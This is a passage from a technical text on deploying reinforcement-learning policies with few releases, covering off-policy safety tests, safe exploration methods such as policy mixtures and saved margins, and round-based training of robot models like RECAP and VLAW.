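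Their experiments had only one decision per person, but the same idea should help even more over long horizons. If the baseline gathered the data, the ratio is exactly 1 at every step where the candidate copies it. If the candidate departs from the baseline at five of 50 steps, with a ratio of 1.2 each time, the largest weight is about 2.5, compared with about 9,100 if it departs at all 50.

In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) describe a planner for automated vehicles that falls back on a set of fixed driving rules unless its learned policy does better. The planner updates that policy only after a bootstrap test. They report 30.7% greater driving efficiency than with the rules alone. They describe the improvement as monotonic, but the test supports this only with high probability, and the bootstrap is approximate.

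### What a passing result leaves out

All these tests depend on the future resembling the past. Theocharous and colleagues checked this on about 300,000 trajectories from the website of a hotel and entertainment company. When they estimated a new policy's click rate from the data in the order it arrived, the estimate fell from about 10% to almost zero and later rose nearly to its starting level. The first 100,000 trajectories differed from the next 60,000 by far more than chance would explain, so a narrow confidence bound from the early data would have been badly wrong a little later.

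They then treated the estimates as a time series and forecast the next value. The typical error was 0.025, compared with 0.036 when they averaged all past data. On more stable data from a bank, the two methods did equally well. The forecast comes with no guarantee, though, and Theocharous and colleagues consider a confident forecast infeasible if conditions can change in any way. Abstaining offers limited protection. Sawarni and colleagues show that when outcomes may shift by up to a fixed amount, choosing at random between two treatments loses half as much in the worst case as committing to one.

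Old records can also be misleading when they omit the reasons for past decisions. Suppose physicians gave the full course mainly to patients who seemed determined to get well, and nobody recorded this impression. Those patients would have done better on either course, so the full course would look more effective than it is. To rule out this bias, Cho and colleagues explicitly assume that treatment in the data depends only on recorded characteristics. A randomized experiment satisfies this assumption. So does a batch from the deployment loop if staff follow the policy, because the probability of every action is known. The risk of bias is greatest for the first candidate policy, which is often based on logs of human decisions.

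A related assumption is that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Theocharous and colleagues give the example of a theme park that recommends the same tour to every visitor, which overcrowds some attractions. Records from days when few people took that tour wouldn't show this overcrowding.

The test also misses any harm that the reward doesn't measure. A website that counts clicks per visit may approve a policy that gets quick clicks but drives people away, because the average leaves out the visits they would have made. Counting each person's clicks over the whole campaign corrects this mistake. For known dangers, the method of Berducci and Grosu tests each safety cost separately, so a high reward can't compensate for more accidents. This works only for harms that someone has thought to record. Even when the reward measures everything relevant, a policy can raise the average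 reward while making a minority of patients worse off.

### Simulation, shadow running and staged release

A simulator lets the operator try the candidate in situations that are rare in the records, such as a sudden equipment failure. The operator can also use it to test the safety check. Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on data from a large company's website, ran the whole improvement loop in it several times, and computed the true value of each approved policy from 20,000 simulated trajectories. This let them count the check's mistakes, which a company can't do with real records, although the count is only as reliable as the simulator.

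In shadow running, the candidate receives live data and chooses actions, but the system carries out only the baseline's actions, so nobody is exposed to the new policy. Staff can check whether the software handles missing values and responds in time, and how often the two policies disagree. They can also ask an expert to review the disagreements. If the baseline randomizes its actions, the operator can also compute the importance weights and find out early whether they are too large for a useful test.

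Shadow running can't show what the candidate's actions would lead to. After the candidate first disagrees with the baseline, the patient's condition reflects the baseline's treatment, so the candidate's later recommendations may concern states that it would never have produced. A candidate can therefore look sensible at every step of shadow running and still do badly over a course of treatment.

A staged release provides the missing evidence by first giving the candidate to a small random share of people. Their returns can be averaged without weights. With 500 trajectories, Hoeffding's margin at 95% confidence is about 0.055, which is small enough to detect a policy that earns 0.50 instead of 0.60 but far too large to confirm a gain of 0.02. Confirming that gain takes about 3,700 trajectories, a hundredth of what the weighted test needed when $b$ was 10. The people who remain on the baseline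 experience the same season and news, so a change in conditions is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the policy. Each person should stay with one policy throughout, as the banks' visitors did, because switching midway mixes the effects of both.

A staged release can still miss harms that appear late or only when everyone uses the new policy. Each stage also deploys a different random mixture of the old and new policies, so going from 5% to 40% to everyone takes three deployments. A clinic that planned five for the whole project would have two left.

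## Exploring when every deployed policy must be safe

A safety test requires evidence that a policy is safe. Exploration policies usually lack that evidence because they are deployed to try behaviour whose rewards the existing data contain little information about. Small changes from the policies that collected the data are easier to approve, but a learner with only five or ten deployments can't make many of them.

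### How a safe learner gets stuck

Suppose a clinic gives each patient one of three treatments, A, B or C. Their average returns are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, but the clinic doesn't know this. The baseline policy gives A and B equally often and never gives C, so its average return is 0.55. Each new policy must be at least as good as the one in use.

The first batch shows that B is better than A. "Always B" passes the test, and the clinic deploys it, with a value of 0.60. The next candidate policy gives C to one patient in ten. Nobody in the records had C, so importance weighting assigns zero reward to those patients and estimates the policy's value at $0.9\times0.6=0.54$. The policy fails the test, although its true value is 0.63. The next batch contains only patients on B, so the policy fails again. Larger batches only make the estimate of 0.54 more precise, so the clinic never improves on 0.60.

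In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) tested a safe learner in a simulated recommender system built from about a million film ratings. The old policy chose among 800 films, and 200 others were new. The safe learner trained on 500,000 recorded recommendations and had to keep at least 95% of the old policy's value. It never broke this limit, but it hardly ever recommended a new film, even when the old policy did far worse than random choice. Two learners without the safety test recommended new films much more often, but with some old policies they frequently broke the limit.

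Caution also slows learning when no action is new. Berducci and Grosu trained a cart to balance a pole, deploying only updates that passed a safety test. Their learner made no updates while it had little data, and with a well-chosen learning rate it reached the best return later than a learner without the test. When the learning rate was ten times as high, their learner still improved steadily, while the costs of the one without the test fluctuated widely.

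### A small share for the explorer

Huang and colleagues sketch a way out in an appendix to their paper on deployment complexity. They add a safety condition to the definition:

$$J(\pi_{i+1})\ge J(\pi_i)-\varepsilon.$$

Each deployed policy may be worse than the last by at most $\varepsilon$. They don't demand an improvement every time, because the learner has to visit unfamiliar states to find a near-optimal policy. Their strategy has three steps for each deployment:

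1. An offline algorithm uses all the data so far to compute a cautious policy, which avoids whatever the data cover badly.
2. An exploration algorithm, such as one of the layer-by-layer plans, uses the same data to compute an exploratory policy.
3. The learner deploys a mixture of the two. Each trajectory follows the explorer with probability $\alpha$ and the cautious policy otherwise.

Suppose the current policy is worth 70, the cautious candidate 75, and the explorer possibly as little as 20. The clinic allows a drop of 2, so the mixture must be worth at least 68:

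$$75(1-\alpha)+20\alpha\ge 68.$$

The explorer can then collect at most 7/55 of the trajectories, or 12.7%. If the exploration plan needs 1,000 trajectories, the batch must hold about 7,860, nearly eight times as many, but the number of deployments stays the same. Huang and colleagues' guarantees for their exploration algorithms still hold if each batch grows from $N$ to about $N/\alpha$ trajectories. Their definition only requires batches of polynomial size, so by that measure the safety requirement doesn't reduce deployment efficiency.

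The share is sensitive to what the clinic can guarantee about each policy:

| Cautious policy worth at least | Explorer worth at least | Largest share for the explorer | Growth of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 12.7% | 7.9 times |
| 75 | 0 | 9.3% | 10.7 times |
| 71 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 times |
| 70 | 20 | 4.0% | 25 times |

If the estimate for the cautious policy is 75 but its lower confidence bound is 71, the clinic should use 71. The offline algorithm matters as much as the explorer, because any improvement it can guarantee allows more exploration. Huang and colleagues don't specify this algorithm but assume that it guarantees some improvement.

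Their condition compares each policy only with the one before, so ten deployments that each lose 2 could take the clinic from 70 to 50 without breaking the rule. A fixed floor of 68 would prevent this and also allow more exploration later. Once the cautious policy reaches 90, the explorer could take 31% of the trajectories, and the batch would need to be only about three times as large as the plan requires.

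The mixture protects average performance without protecting the patients who are assigned the explorer. In the batch of 7,860, about 1,000 patients follow a policy that may be worth 20, while the rest follow one worth 75. A larger batch adds patients whose better results offset theirs in the average, but it doesn't reduce the number who explore.

A clinic that treats 1,000 patients at a time can't enlarge its batch. Huang and colleagues point out that it can instead deploy the same policy repeatedly until it has enough data, which takes eight deployments here. A plan with ten deployments then grows to 80, though the clinic would have to prepare and review only ten mixtures. This is probably wasteful, since the learner ignores what it could have learned after each group of patients.

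Some ways of collecting exploratory trajectories are also better than others. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) shows that mixing the policy in use with uniformly random actions is safe but generally suboptimal. Uniform randomization uses up part of the allowed loss on actions that the data already show to be bad. According to *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), the better solution comes from G-optimal design, which Qiao and Wang used to choose mixtures without a safety limit.

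### Several safe policies at once

Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, explore without deploying any policy that has failed a test. Complex problems often have many policies of similar quality that act differently. On a grid where an agent can go up, right or diagonally to its goal, two policies can take nearly the same number of steps and still disagree in most squares. Cohen and colleagues deploy several such policies together and learn from the differences. Each round has five steps:

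1. The learner divides the round's trajectories equally among the approved policies. It splits each policy's data into a training set and a test set, as Daedalus does.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound on the average return in the test set. New policies have to reach this value, which tends to rise as the deployed policies improve.
3. It trains one candidate on all the training data and the others on random resamples. Each resample includes data from every earlier round.
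4. It tests every candidate on the test set with importance weighting and a t-test.
5. It deploys all the candidates that pass, or keeps the current set if none does.

Deploying different policies helps because importance weighting gives more precise estimates for candidates that resemble the policy that gathered the data. For example, suppose there is a single choice between two treatments, and policy X gives the first treatment 90% of the time while policy Y gives it 10% of the time. If X gathers all the data, the average squared weight is 1 for a candidate like X and 8.1 for a candidate like Y. A thousand trajectories then give an effective sample size of about 1,000 for the first candidate and 123 for the second, so the second will probably fail the safety test even if it is just as good. If X and Y each gather half the data, the average squared weight is 4.6 for both candidates.

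Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Dividing the data equally gives the same average variance of the estimates as picking one approved policy at random. When the learner doesn't yet know its next candidates, an equal division also minimizes the worst-case distance from the division that would make the variances most alike. The theorem gives no bound on the number of deployments. Their estimator wastes some information. In the example, dividing by the average probability under X and Y, instead of the probability under whichever policy acted, would reduce 4.6 to 1.6.

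They compared the method with a version that trains, tests and deploys only one candidate per round. The tests used the grid, the mountain car, and Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing itself up. Total return over all rounds was higher in each:

| Task | One safe policy | Several safe policies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 605.0 | 675.6 | 11.7% |
| Mountain car | 362.0 | 381.3 | 5.3% |
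| Acrobot | 417.1 | 430.1 | 3.1% |

On the grid, with 40 trajectories per round and 50 runs, the diverse version led from the seventh round on and reached an average return of 0.73, against 0.65 for the single-policy version. It approved an optimal policy in every run, after 16 rounds on average, while the single-policy version took 22 rounds on average and failed in five runs. The rate of wrongly approved policies stayed well below 5% on all three tasks.

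Saving six deployments out of 22 is a useful gain, but the grid suits the method especially well because it has 64 optimal policies. On the other two tasks, each candidate was a blend of 90% an earlier policy and 10% a new one, because candidates with a smaller share of the earlier policy needed many more rounds. This limited the candidates' diversity, which may explain the smaller gains. Cohen and colleagues expect little benefit where good policies are all alike, such as in a corridor with the goal at one end. The benefit can also shrink as the policies approach the optimum.

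The test for several candidates is weaker than the one Cho and colleagues use. It limits the expected share of bad policies among those that pass, whereas theirs limits the chance of approving any bad policy. If 20 policies pass with that share limited to 5%, one of them may well be bad. The method also wouldn't help the clinic that never tries treatment C, since every policy that includes C fails the test. To learn about C, the clinic has to give it to some patients before the data support it.

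### Saving a margin and spending it later

Kiyohara and colleagues' method, DEPSUE, allows such trials when earlier policies have done well enough. It requires the average value over all deployments so far to stay above a floor, so if the first policy exceeds the floor, the second may fall below it by a corresponding amount.

Suppose the floor in the clinic is 0.55, the baseline's value. "Always B" has a value of 0.60 in the first deployment, which is 0.05 above the floor, so the second policy needs a value of only 0.50. It can therefore give C to one patient in six, even if C turns out to be worthless. Without the margin from the first deployment, it could give C to only one patient in twelve. These figures ignore estimation error, which would reduce both shares.

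DEPSUE increased the share of new films in the simulation as the number of deployments rose from one to two to five, although the total amount of data stayed the same. A second experiment used documents with 10,000 possible labels, 2,000 of them new. The table gives the share of new labels and the value relative to the old policy:

| Old policy | One deployment | Five deployments | 5% random new labels |
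|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 9.1%, value 1.094 | 10.8%, value 1.032 | 5.0%, value 0.992 |
| Medium | 3.2%, value 1.099 | 6.7%, value 1.010 | 5.0%, value 0.984 |
| Near-optimal | 1.1%, value 1.038 | 2.4%, value 0.968 | 5.0%, value 0.978 |

More deployments led to more exploration, and the value fell as the learner used its margin. When the old policy was already near-optimal, the learner could save little margin. In that case, a fixed share of 5% for random new labels explored more than DEPSUE with five deployments and had a slightly higher value. Kiyohara and colleagues write that DEPSUE satisfied the limit perfectly, but with five deployments and the near-optimal policy it broke the limit in two of 30 runs. The experiments involve only one decision per user, so they don't show whether a saved margin would last through exploration of many layers.

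### The price in trajectories and in deployments

A saved margin doesn't help if every trajectory must meet the floor in expectation. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies this stricter rule for tabular problems. Its algorithm, StepMix, follows the baseline for the first part of a trajectory and an optimistic policy afterwards. It switches as early as it can while keeping a lower bound on the value above the floor. In a three-stage clinic, it might start by exploring only at stage 3, where at most a third of the possible relief is at risk. The data then cover only the stage-3 states that the baseline reaches.

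StepMix pays for safety with an extra term in the regret. Let $\Delta_0$ be the baseline's shortfall from the optimum and $\kappa$ the distance between the baseline and the floor. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term, the regret over $T$ trajectories is at most

$$\sqrt{H^3SAT}+H^3SA\,\Delta_0\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2}+\frac{S}{\kappa}\right).$$

The second term, which comes from the safety requirement, doesn't grow with $T$, so it eventually becomes small compared with the first, but this can take a very long time. For the clinic with ten states, two courses and three stages, setting $\Delta_0=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.1$ makes the second term 54,000, and the first term isn't as large until after 5.4 million patients. A 2022 lower bound that Li and colleagues cite shows that some extra term of this kind is unavoidable, even if only the cumulative reward has to stay above the floor.

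In the StepMix experiments on small random problems, the algorithm broke no safety limits and converged to the optimal policy. OptPess-LP, a rival algorithm with a proven regret bound, kept to the baseline policy throughout. An algorithm guaranteed to be safe and to learn eventually can therefore still learn little from the number of trajectories an operator has.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) explains why deploying only safe policies can be enough to learn about unsafe ones. The learner starts from a known safe policy and repeatedly deploys the policy it is most uncertain about, among those it can show to be safe. Suppose an unsafe policy becomes acceptable when the learner mixes 10% of it with the safe one. The uncertainty about the mixture is at least a tenth of the uncertainty about the unsafe policy,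 so once the uncertainty about every safe mixture is below 0.01, the uncertainty about the unsafe policy is below 0.1. This argument requires the safety limit to apply to expected cost, because if no single trajectory may exceed the limit, even a 1% share of the unsafe policy is too much.

The price is again in trajectories. Without a limit, the number needed in a table of states is of order $HS^2A/\varepsilon^2$. With one, it becomes

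$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the cost limit and the cost of the safest policy, and $\kappa$ is the corresponding gap for the known safe policy. With costs between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.05$, the learner needs 125 times as many trajectories. "Nearly no additional" in the title is right about how the number grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the constant factor can be large.

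Neither algorithm limits the number of policy changes. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) comes closer for linear problems by proving that its learner deploys the known safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. But this bound counts only the trajectories spent on the safe policy, and the learner may change its exploration policy after each of the others.

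Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, schedule policy updates in advance so that the expected number of harmful updates stays below a budget. In their model, the best waiting time between updates grows roughly with $\log(T/b)$, where $T$ is the number of periods and $b$ the budget. Over 1,000 periods, cutting the budget from one harmful update to 0.1 lengthens the wait by about a third, because the logarithm rises from 6.9 to 9.2. In one simulation with a budget of 0.01, their schedule kept 82% of the gain from updating every period, while evenly spaced updates kept 53%. On data from a large stroke trial, their schedule did at least as well as each of the simpler rules at every budget.

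But Zhou and colleagues assume that the deployed policy does not affect the data, so their learner never has to explore. Under that assumption, waiting is always safer because the data improve in the meantime. The clinic that gives only treatment B, however, learns nothing about treatment C by waiting.

None of these theorems shows how many extra deployments safety requires when a learner has to explore. The mixture strategy gives an upper limit. It needs no extra deployments if batches can grow by a factor of $1/\alpha$, and with a fixed batch size it multiplies the number of deployments by at most about $1/\alpha$. Nobody has shown that a learner with fixed batches needs that many, and the true number may be much lower.

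### Deciding what to protect

The operator first has to decide whose results the limit covers:

| What must meet the limit | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all deployments | DEPSUE | A later group gets a poor policy |
| The average over one deployment | Mixture of cautious and exploratory policies | The people who get the explorer do badly |
| The expected return of each policy | Diverse Exploration | Single trajectories go badly |
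| Every single trajectory | A fallback that stops dangerous actions | The data cover risky states poorly |

A website that risks a few lost clicks can use a safety limit averaged across policies, but such a limit is hard to defend in medicine, because one patient's recovery doesn't compensate another for harm. Even a limit on each policy's expected return may not be enough in medicine. *SHAPO* (2026) warns that a policy with a low expected cost can occasionally produce a trajectory with a very high cost. If 1% of trajectories have a cost of 100 and the rest have a cost of zero, the expected cost is only 1.

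The choice between larger batches and more deployments depends on how much harm the explorer does and whether that is known. If the harm is small and known, a large batch finishes sooner. If nobody knows how bad the explorer is, an operator may prefer to start with a small share and raise it after seeing the results. In the example with values 75 and 20, the clinic had to assume the worst about the explorer. If results from a first group show that the explorer is worth at least 50, the permitted share rises from 12.7% to 28%. The remaining batches can then be less than half as large, so one extra deployment can reduce the data needed by thousands of patients.

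Letting physicians override the explorer protects patients, but it also reduces exploration. If physicians reject 40% of the explorer's recommendations at each of three stages, only about 216 of every 1,000 trajectories follow it to the end. The lost trajectories are also likely to be those in which the explorer recommended something unusual. And if physicians act on unrecorded impressions, later estimates can be biased in the same way as those from old hospital logs.

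The clinic can avoid part of this problem by writing a rule before the deployment, such as returning any patient whose pain score rises above 8 to the baseline treatment. The rule is then part of the deployed policy, so the probability of every action is still known. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) automates a similar fallback, in which a known safe policy takes over when continued exploration could exceed the cost budget. Physicians still need the right to step in when the rule misses something. They should record the time and the reason, so that the learner can attribute the rest of that trajectory to the physician.

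## Running the loop on robots and in live services

Recent work on robot arms follows the deployment loop closely, with dozens or hundreds of attempts at a task in each round. Several robots have reached useful success rates in one to three rounds, far fewer than the theory's worst cases require. But each began with a policy trained on human demonstrations, and in many runs a person takes over when the robot is about to fail.

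### Learning from a batch of attempts

Dong and colleagues ran the loop on six simulated manipulation tasks, such as lifting, stacking and threading. For each task they trained a first policy on 5 to 100 demonstrations, enough for it to succeed 30 to 65% of the time. They then collected 200 trajectories in each of 10 to 20 rounds, and retrained on all the data after each round.

In their first comparison, learning a value function beat imitation. Plain imitation did worst because it copies failures along with successes. Filtered imitation, which copies only the successful trajectories, often stopped improving early.

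Suppose, for example, that a roll of tape lies on the left of a table in 100 trajectories and on the right in another 100. The policy succeeds 90 times on the left and 5 times on the right. Keeping only the successes leaves 95 trajectories, so the robot gets few new examples from the side where it most needs to improve. The filter also discards the useful parts of failed trajectories. If the robot grasped the tape in 60 of them and then missed the hook, those 60 good grasps are discarded too. A value function can use them, because they lead to states from which other trajectories succeeded. Once a policy reproduces its own successes well, training on more of them changes little.

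Filtered imitation also gained little from larger batches. Dong and colleagues varied the number of trajectories per round, between 50 and 200 for most tasks. The value-based method, by contrast, did clearly better with more data on all tasks but one. This matters when deployments are few, because collecting larger batches is the main way to compensate.

The second comparison tested two ways to get actions from the value function. One retrains the policy to imitate high-value actions more strongly. The other leaves the policy as a plain imitator, draws several actions from it at each step and carries out the one with the highest estimated value. Retraining gave a better first policy on nearly every task but then failed to improve on any of them. Dong and colleagues suspect that a policy trained this way adjusts poorly when new data shift the mix of actions.

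Choosing among samples works only if the policy sometimes produces a good action. If it does so 20% of the time, ten samples include at least one good action 89% of the time. The third comparison therefore tested how varied a policy's samples can be. A Gaussian policy describes its actions by an average and a spread. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action leads straight into it. A diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action in several steps, can represent both routes. Diffusion policies did considerably better than Gaussian ones, even when both chose among samples.

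Dong and colleagues link this result to the limit on updates. An online learner's policy changes after every step, so it keeps producing new actions even if its form is simple, while a policy that stays fixed for 200 trajectories can try only the actions it could already produce at the start.

Adding noise to the actions widens that range. Dong and colleagues used noise that changes gradually, so successive errors point in similar directions. Twenty-five independent nudges of 1 mm typically move a gripper about 5 mm because they partly cancel out, while 25 nudges in the same direction move it 25 mm. The noise raised performance at every batch size and barely changed the success rate of the policy gathering the data. It didn't increase the benefit of larger batches, probably because larger batches are more varied anyway.

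They also tried the method on a real arm that had to hang a roll of tape on a hook. The policy started from five demonstrations, and three rounds of 30 trajectories improved its success rate by 30%. Filtered imitation brought no improvement. A third method, which trained a value function on 90 trajectories but kept using the first policy to generate proposals, did worst. Like the simulations, this result suggests that both the value function and the policy need the new batches, though it comes from one task with little data.

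### Large robot models in one or two rounds

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, describe how the robotics company Physical Intelligence improves such a model with a method called RECAP. The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of one task. Each round after that has four steps:

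1. The robots attempt the task with a fixed policy. A person labels each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A value network trains on all the data for the task so far. It predicts how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The software uses these predictions to check whether each action led to more progress than expected over the next 50 steps. It labels roughly the best 40% of the robot's own actions "positive" and the rest "negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
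4. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. In the next deployment the input is always "positive".

The policy therefore learns from failures without copying them. Amin and colleagues compared this method with two standard ways of improving a policy, using the same data from folding T-shirts and shorts. One was the weighted imitation that had failed to improve in the simulations of Dong and colleagues. Both alternatives produced policies that completed far fewer folds per hour.

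Each round also restarts training from the original pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. A bad round can then affect later rounds only through its data. BREMEN instead starts each round from a copy of the last deployed policy.

For T-shirts and shorts, four robots gathered 300 trajectories per round without human corrections. The success rate passed 90% after one round, and after two the robots completed 50% more folds per hour than at the start. For cardboard boxes, each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with human interventions. The final policy succeeded about 90% of the time at folding boxes and at labelling them. The success rate improved after both rounds, but boxes completed per hour fell after the first before rising to twice the starting level after the second. The first new policy could therefore have failed a release test based only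 on boxes per hour, leaving the old policy in place for the next batch.

The espresso task took a single round, with 414 autonomous attempts and 429 with corrections. That round more than doubled the number of successful drinks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One espresso can take 10,000 motor commands, because the robot receives 50 a second for up to 200 seconds. If the difficulty grew with the horizon as it does in a combination lock, one round would have achieved almost nothing.

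Most of the difference comes from the demonstrations, which already contain a route to the end of the task. Amin and colleagues call their exploration largely greedy and say that it relies on randomness in the policy and on human interventions to find new solutions. They consider this reasonable when the first policy already acts sensibly. Dong and colleagues leave open how to begin with a policy that never succeeds. The results on robots therefore give little evidence about how many deployments a learner needs when nobody can demonstrate the task.

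The effect of the corrections is also hard to separate from that of reinforcement learning. In one test, RECAP was used to train a robot not to fold a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 trajectories, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues credit this result to reinforcement learning alone in their main text, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for this test as well as about 1,000 autonomous ones.

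### Adding imagined attempts between rounds

*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of real attempts by adding simulated ones generated in a world model. As in BREMEN, the policy trains on imagined trajectories between deployments, but VLAW's model predicts video. The five kinds of task include scooping snacks, erasing a whiteboard and opening a book, which are difficult to predict because they involve contact and soft materials.

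In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts at each kind of task. Guo and colleagues retrained the video model on these attempts, then used it to generate 500 imagined attempts for each kind. A vision-language model picked out the successes, and the policy trained on both the real and imagined ones. The average success rate rose 39.2 percentage points above the starting policy's. Guo and colleagues attribute an improvement of 11.6% to the imagined attempts.

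Training on real failures was essential for the video model. Guo and colleagues replayed the recorded actions from 50 short clips in the model and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. A version whose only task data was expert demonstrations predicted success in 11 of the 20 clips where the robot had failed. After training on the robot's own attempts as well, the model made this mistake in only one clip, though it missed four of the 30 real successes instead of two. A policy trained on the first version's output would have copied many movements that don't work.

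VLAW is still a form of filtered imitation, since it discards failures when it trains the policy. It eases the shortage of successes by starting imagined attempts from the same camera image as a real failure. In the tape example, if the policy succeeded in only 5% of attempts from the right, 500 imagined attempts from there would contain about 25 successes. Filtered imitation on real data alone also improved over both rounds in this study, unlike on the tape task, so it doesn't always stall immediately. Two rounds may be too few to show where it would stall.

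### Updating while the robot works

Other systems from 2026 update the policy during operation. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) freeze a large robot model after it has trained on demonstrations of the task. They then train two small networks that adjust its actions during the most delicate part, such as lining up a screwdriver. Training took 400 to 1,000 episodes, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. On the screw task, the success rate rose from 20% to 65%.

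These times leave out resets and other overhead. In the Ethernet plug task, collecting five minutes of data from the delicate part took about 40 minutes of experiment time. A supervisor also labels every outcome, steps in when needed and decides when the small networks should take over from the large model. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues list this supervision as a drawback and suggest automating some of it.

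RAPolicy, the system in *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), updates the whole action policy. It trains on a server while the robot keeps working, and sends the robot a new policy after every five updates. On four tasks learned separately, the average success rate rose from 7.5% to 86.3% within one to two hours. On five tasks learned together, it rose from 52% to 88% in two hours. In block stacking, the robot went from no successes in 20 trials to 14, and human corrections probably supplied much of the exploration.

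Yang and colleagues argue that a batch loop wastes time because the robot is idle during training and the computer is idle during data collection. This lost time matters for a robot used only for learning. A factory robot can keep assembling boxes with the old policy while the new one trains, so it loses much less time.

Their experiments don't show how much frequent updating contributes, because they also ran the competing methods without pauses. One of those methods was designed for batches, and it averaged only 35% on the four single tasks. The learning rule also made a large difference within RAPolicy. When they replaced its way of estimating future values with one that evaluates newly predicted actions, success on plugging in a charger reached only about 40% after two hours, while the original reached 100% within 30 minutes. Measuring the effect of frequent updates would require running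 one learning rule on the same task at several update intervals.

| System | Changes of policy | Real data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, tape | 3 rounds | 30 trajectories per round | Success rate up 30% |
| RECAP, shirts and shorts | 2 rounds | 300 per round | Success above 90%, 50% more folds per hour |
| RECAP, boxes | 2 rounds | 960 per round | Twice as many boxes per hour |
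| RECAP, espresso | 1 round | 843 | More than twice as many drinks per hour |
| VLAW | 2 rounds | 50 per kind of task and round | Success rate up 39.2 points |
| RL Token, screw | Continual | 400 to 1,000 episodes across its tasks | Success from 20% to 65% |
| RAPolicy, four tasks | Continual | 1 to 2 hours per task | Success from 7.5% to 86.3% |

The table can't be used to rank the methods because the tasks are too different. The delicate phases in RL Token last 5 to 20 seconds, while a box may take up to ten minutes, so one round of 960 boxes on three robots can take up to 53 hours, excluding resets.

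Frequent updating is most attractive when attempts are short, the outcome is immediately visible and a person has to stand by anyway. A supervisor spending two hours with a robot learning to plug in a charger can stop a bad movement within seconds, and the correction can improve the next policy almost immediately. On longer tasks with several robots, the supervisor would have to watch for days while an untested policy keeps changing. Updating in batches also requires supervision, as RECAP's labels and corrections show, but engineers can test a fixed policy once and then run it on every robot.

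Another way to reduce the effort of each update is to change only a small part of the model. In *Rho*, Bagaria, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep a robot model's action generator fixed and train a small module that chooses the noise the generator starts from. As few as 15 corrected episodes helped the robot handle situations at the edge of its earlier training data. A reviewer would still have to test the robot's behaviour, because the module can select any action the generator can produce.

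### When releases take hours

Some robots already work for paying customers. Ultra uses Physical Intelligence's models to package customer orders, and Weave makes robots that fold laundry. Physical Intelligence reports that after it added Weave's data to its model's pretraining, missed grasps per load fell by 42% and human interventions by 50%. Pretraining data can improve every policy built on the model, but using them means rebuilding the model and then retraining those policies, which is much slower than a round of RECAP.

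An online service has no hardware to install, so it could deploy new policies much faster. Suppose a website can release a new recommendation policy every two hours. Ten deployments then take less than a day, so the website has little reason to collect ten times as much data to avoid a few of them. It would do better with a method that needs less data in total, even if that method changes the policy often.

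Testing then becomes the bottleneck. With 100,000 visits per release and outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.004 at 95% confidence. But twelve releases a day require 4,380 tests a year, and if these share a total error rate of 5%, the margin grows to about 0.0075. Tests of single releases can't reliably confirm smaller gains, although many small gains could add up to a large one. The website's operators could release policies without proof and compare the current policy with an older one every month, but some harmful changes would stay live for a while.

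Deployments become scarce again when outcomes are slow to measure. Suppose the website's operators want to know whether visitors are still subscribers after 30 days. By then they have made 360 more releases, and most visitors have encountered many policies. To measure one policy's effect on subscriptions, they have to keep a group of visitors on that policy for the full 30 days. If they run one such comparison at a time, they can complete only about twelve a year, however quickly they can release software. They can still update every two hours to increase clicks, but they have to choose carefully which policies to test for lasting effects.

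### When the environment changes between rounds

Fast releases help most when conditions change, such as when a factory switches to stiffer cardboard or customers lose interest in an offer. The operator then has to decide how much old data to keep, since some of it will still be accurate and some will be outdated.

*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies this choice for a table of states and actions. It divides time into periods during which the environment stays the same, and calls these periods deployments, although the learner may update its policy after every observation. At each known boundary between periods, at most a share $\eta$ of the rewards and of the transition probabilities can change, but the learner isn't told which.

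The algorithm decides how much past data to use separately for each reward and each set of transition probabilities. It starts with the current period and adds earlier periods one at a time, each time computing a range of plausible values from all the data included so far. It stops when no single value lies in all the ranges. Suppose the current data put a grasp's average reward between 0.10 and 0.50. Adding the previous period gives a range of 0.23 to 0.47. Adding one more gives 0.52 to 0.68, which doesn't overlap the others, so the algorithm keeps two periods for this grasp, even if it keeps fifty for another.

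Maity and colleagues bound the average shortfall from the best policy over any finite number of periods $K$. With $n$ observations per period and a memory of $B$ past periods, the bound is of order

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S}{vn}\left(\frac1K+\frac1B+\kappa\theta\right)},\qquad \theta=\min\{1,\,S\eta/2\},$$

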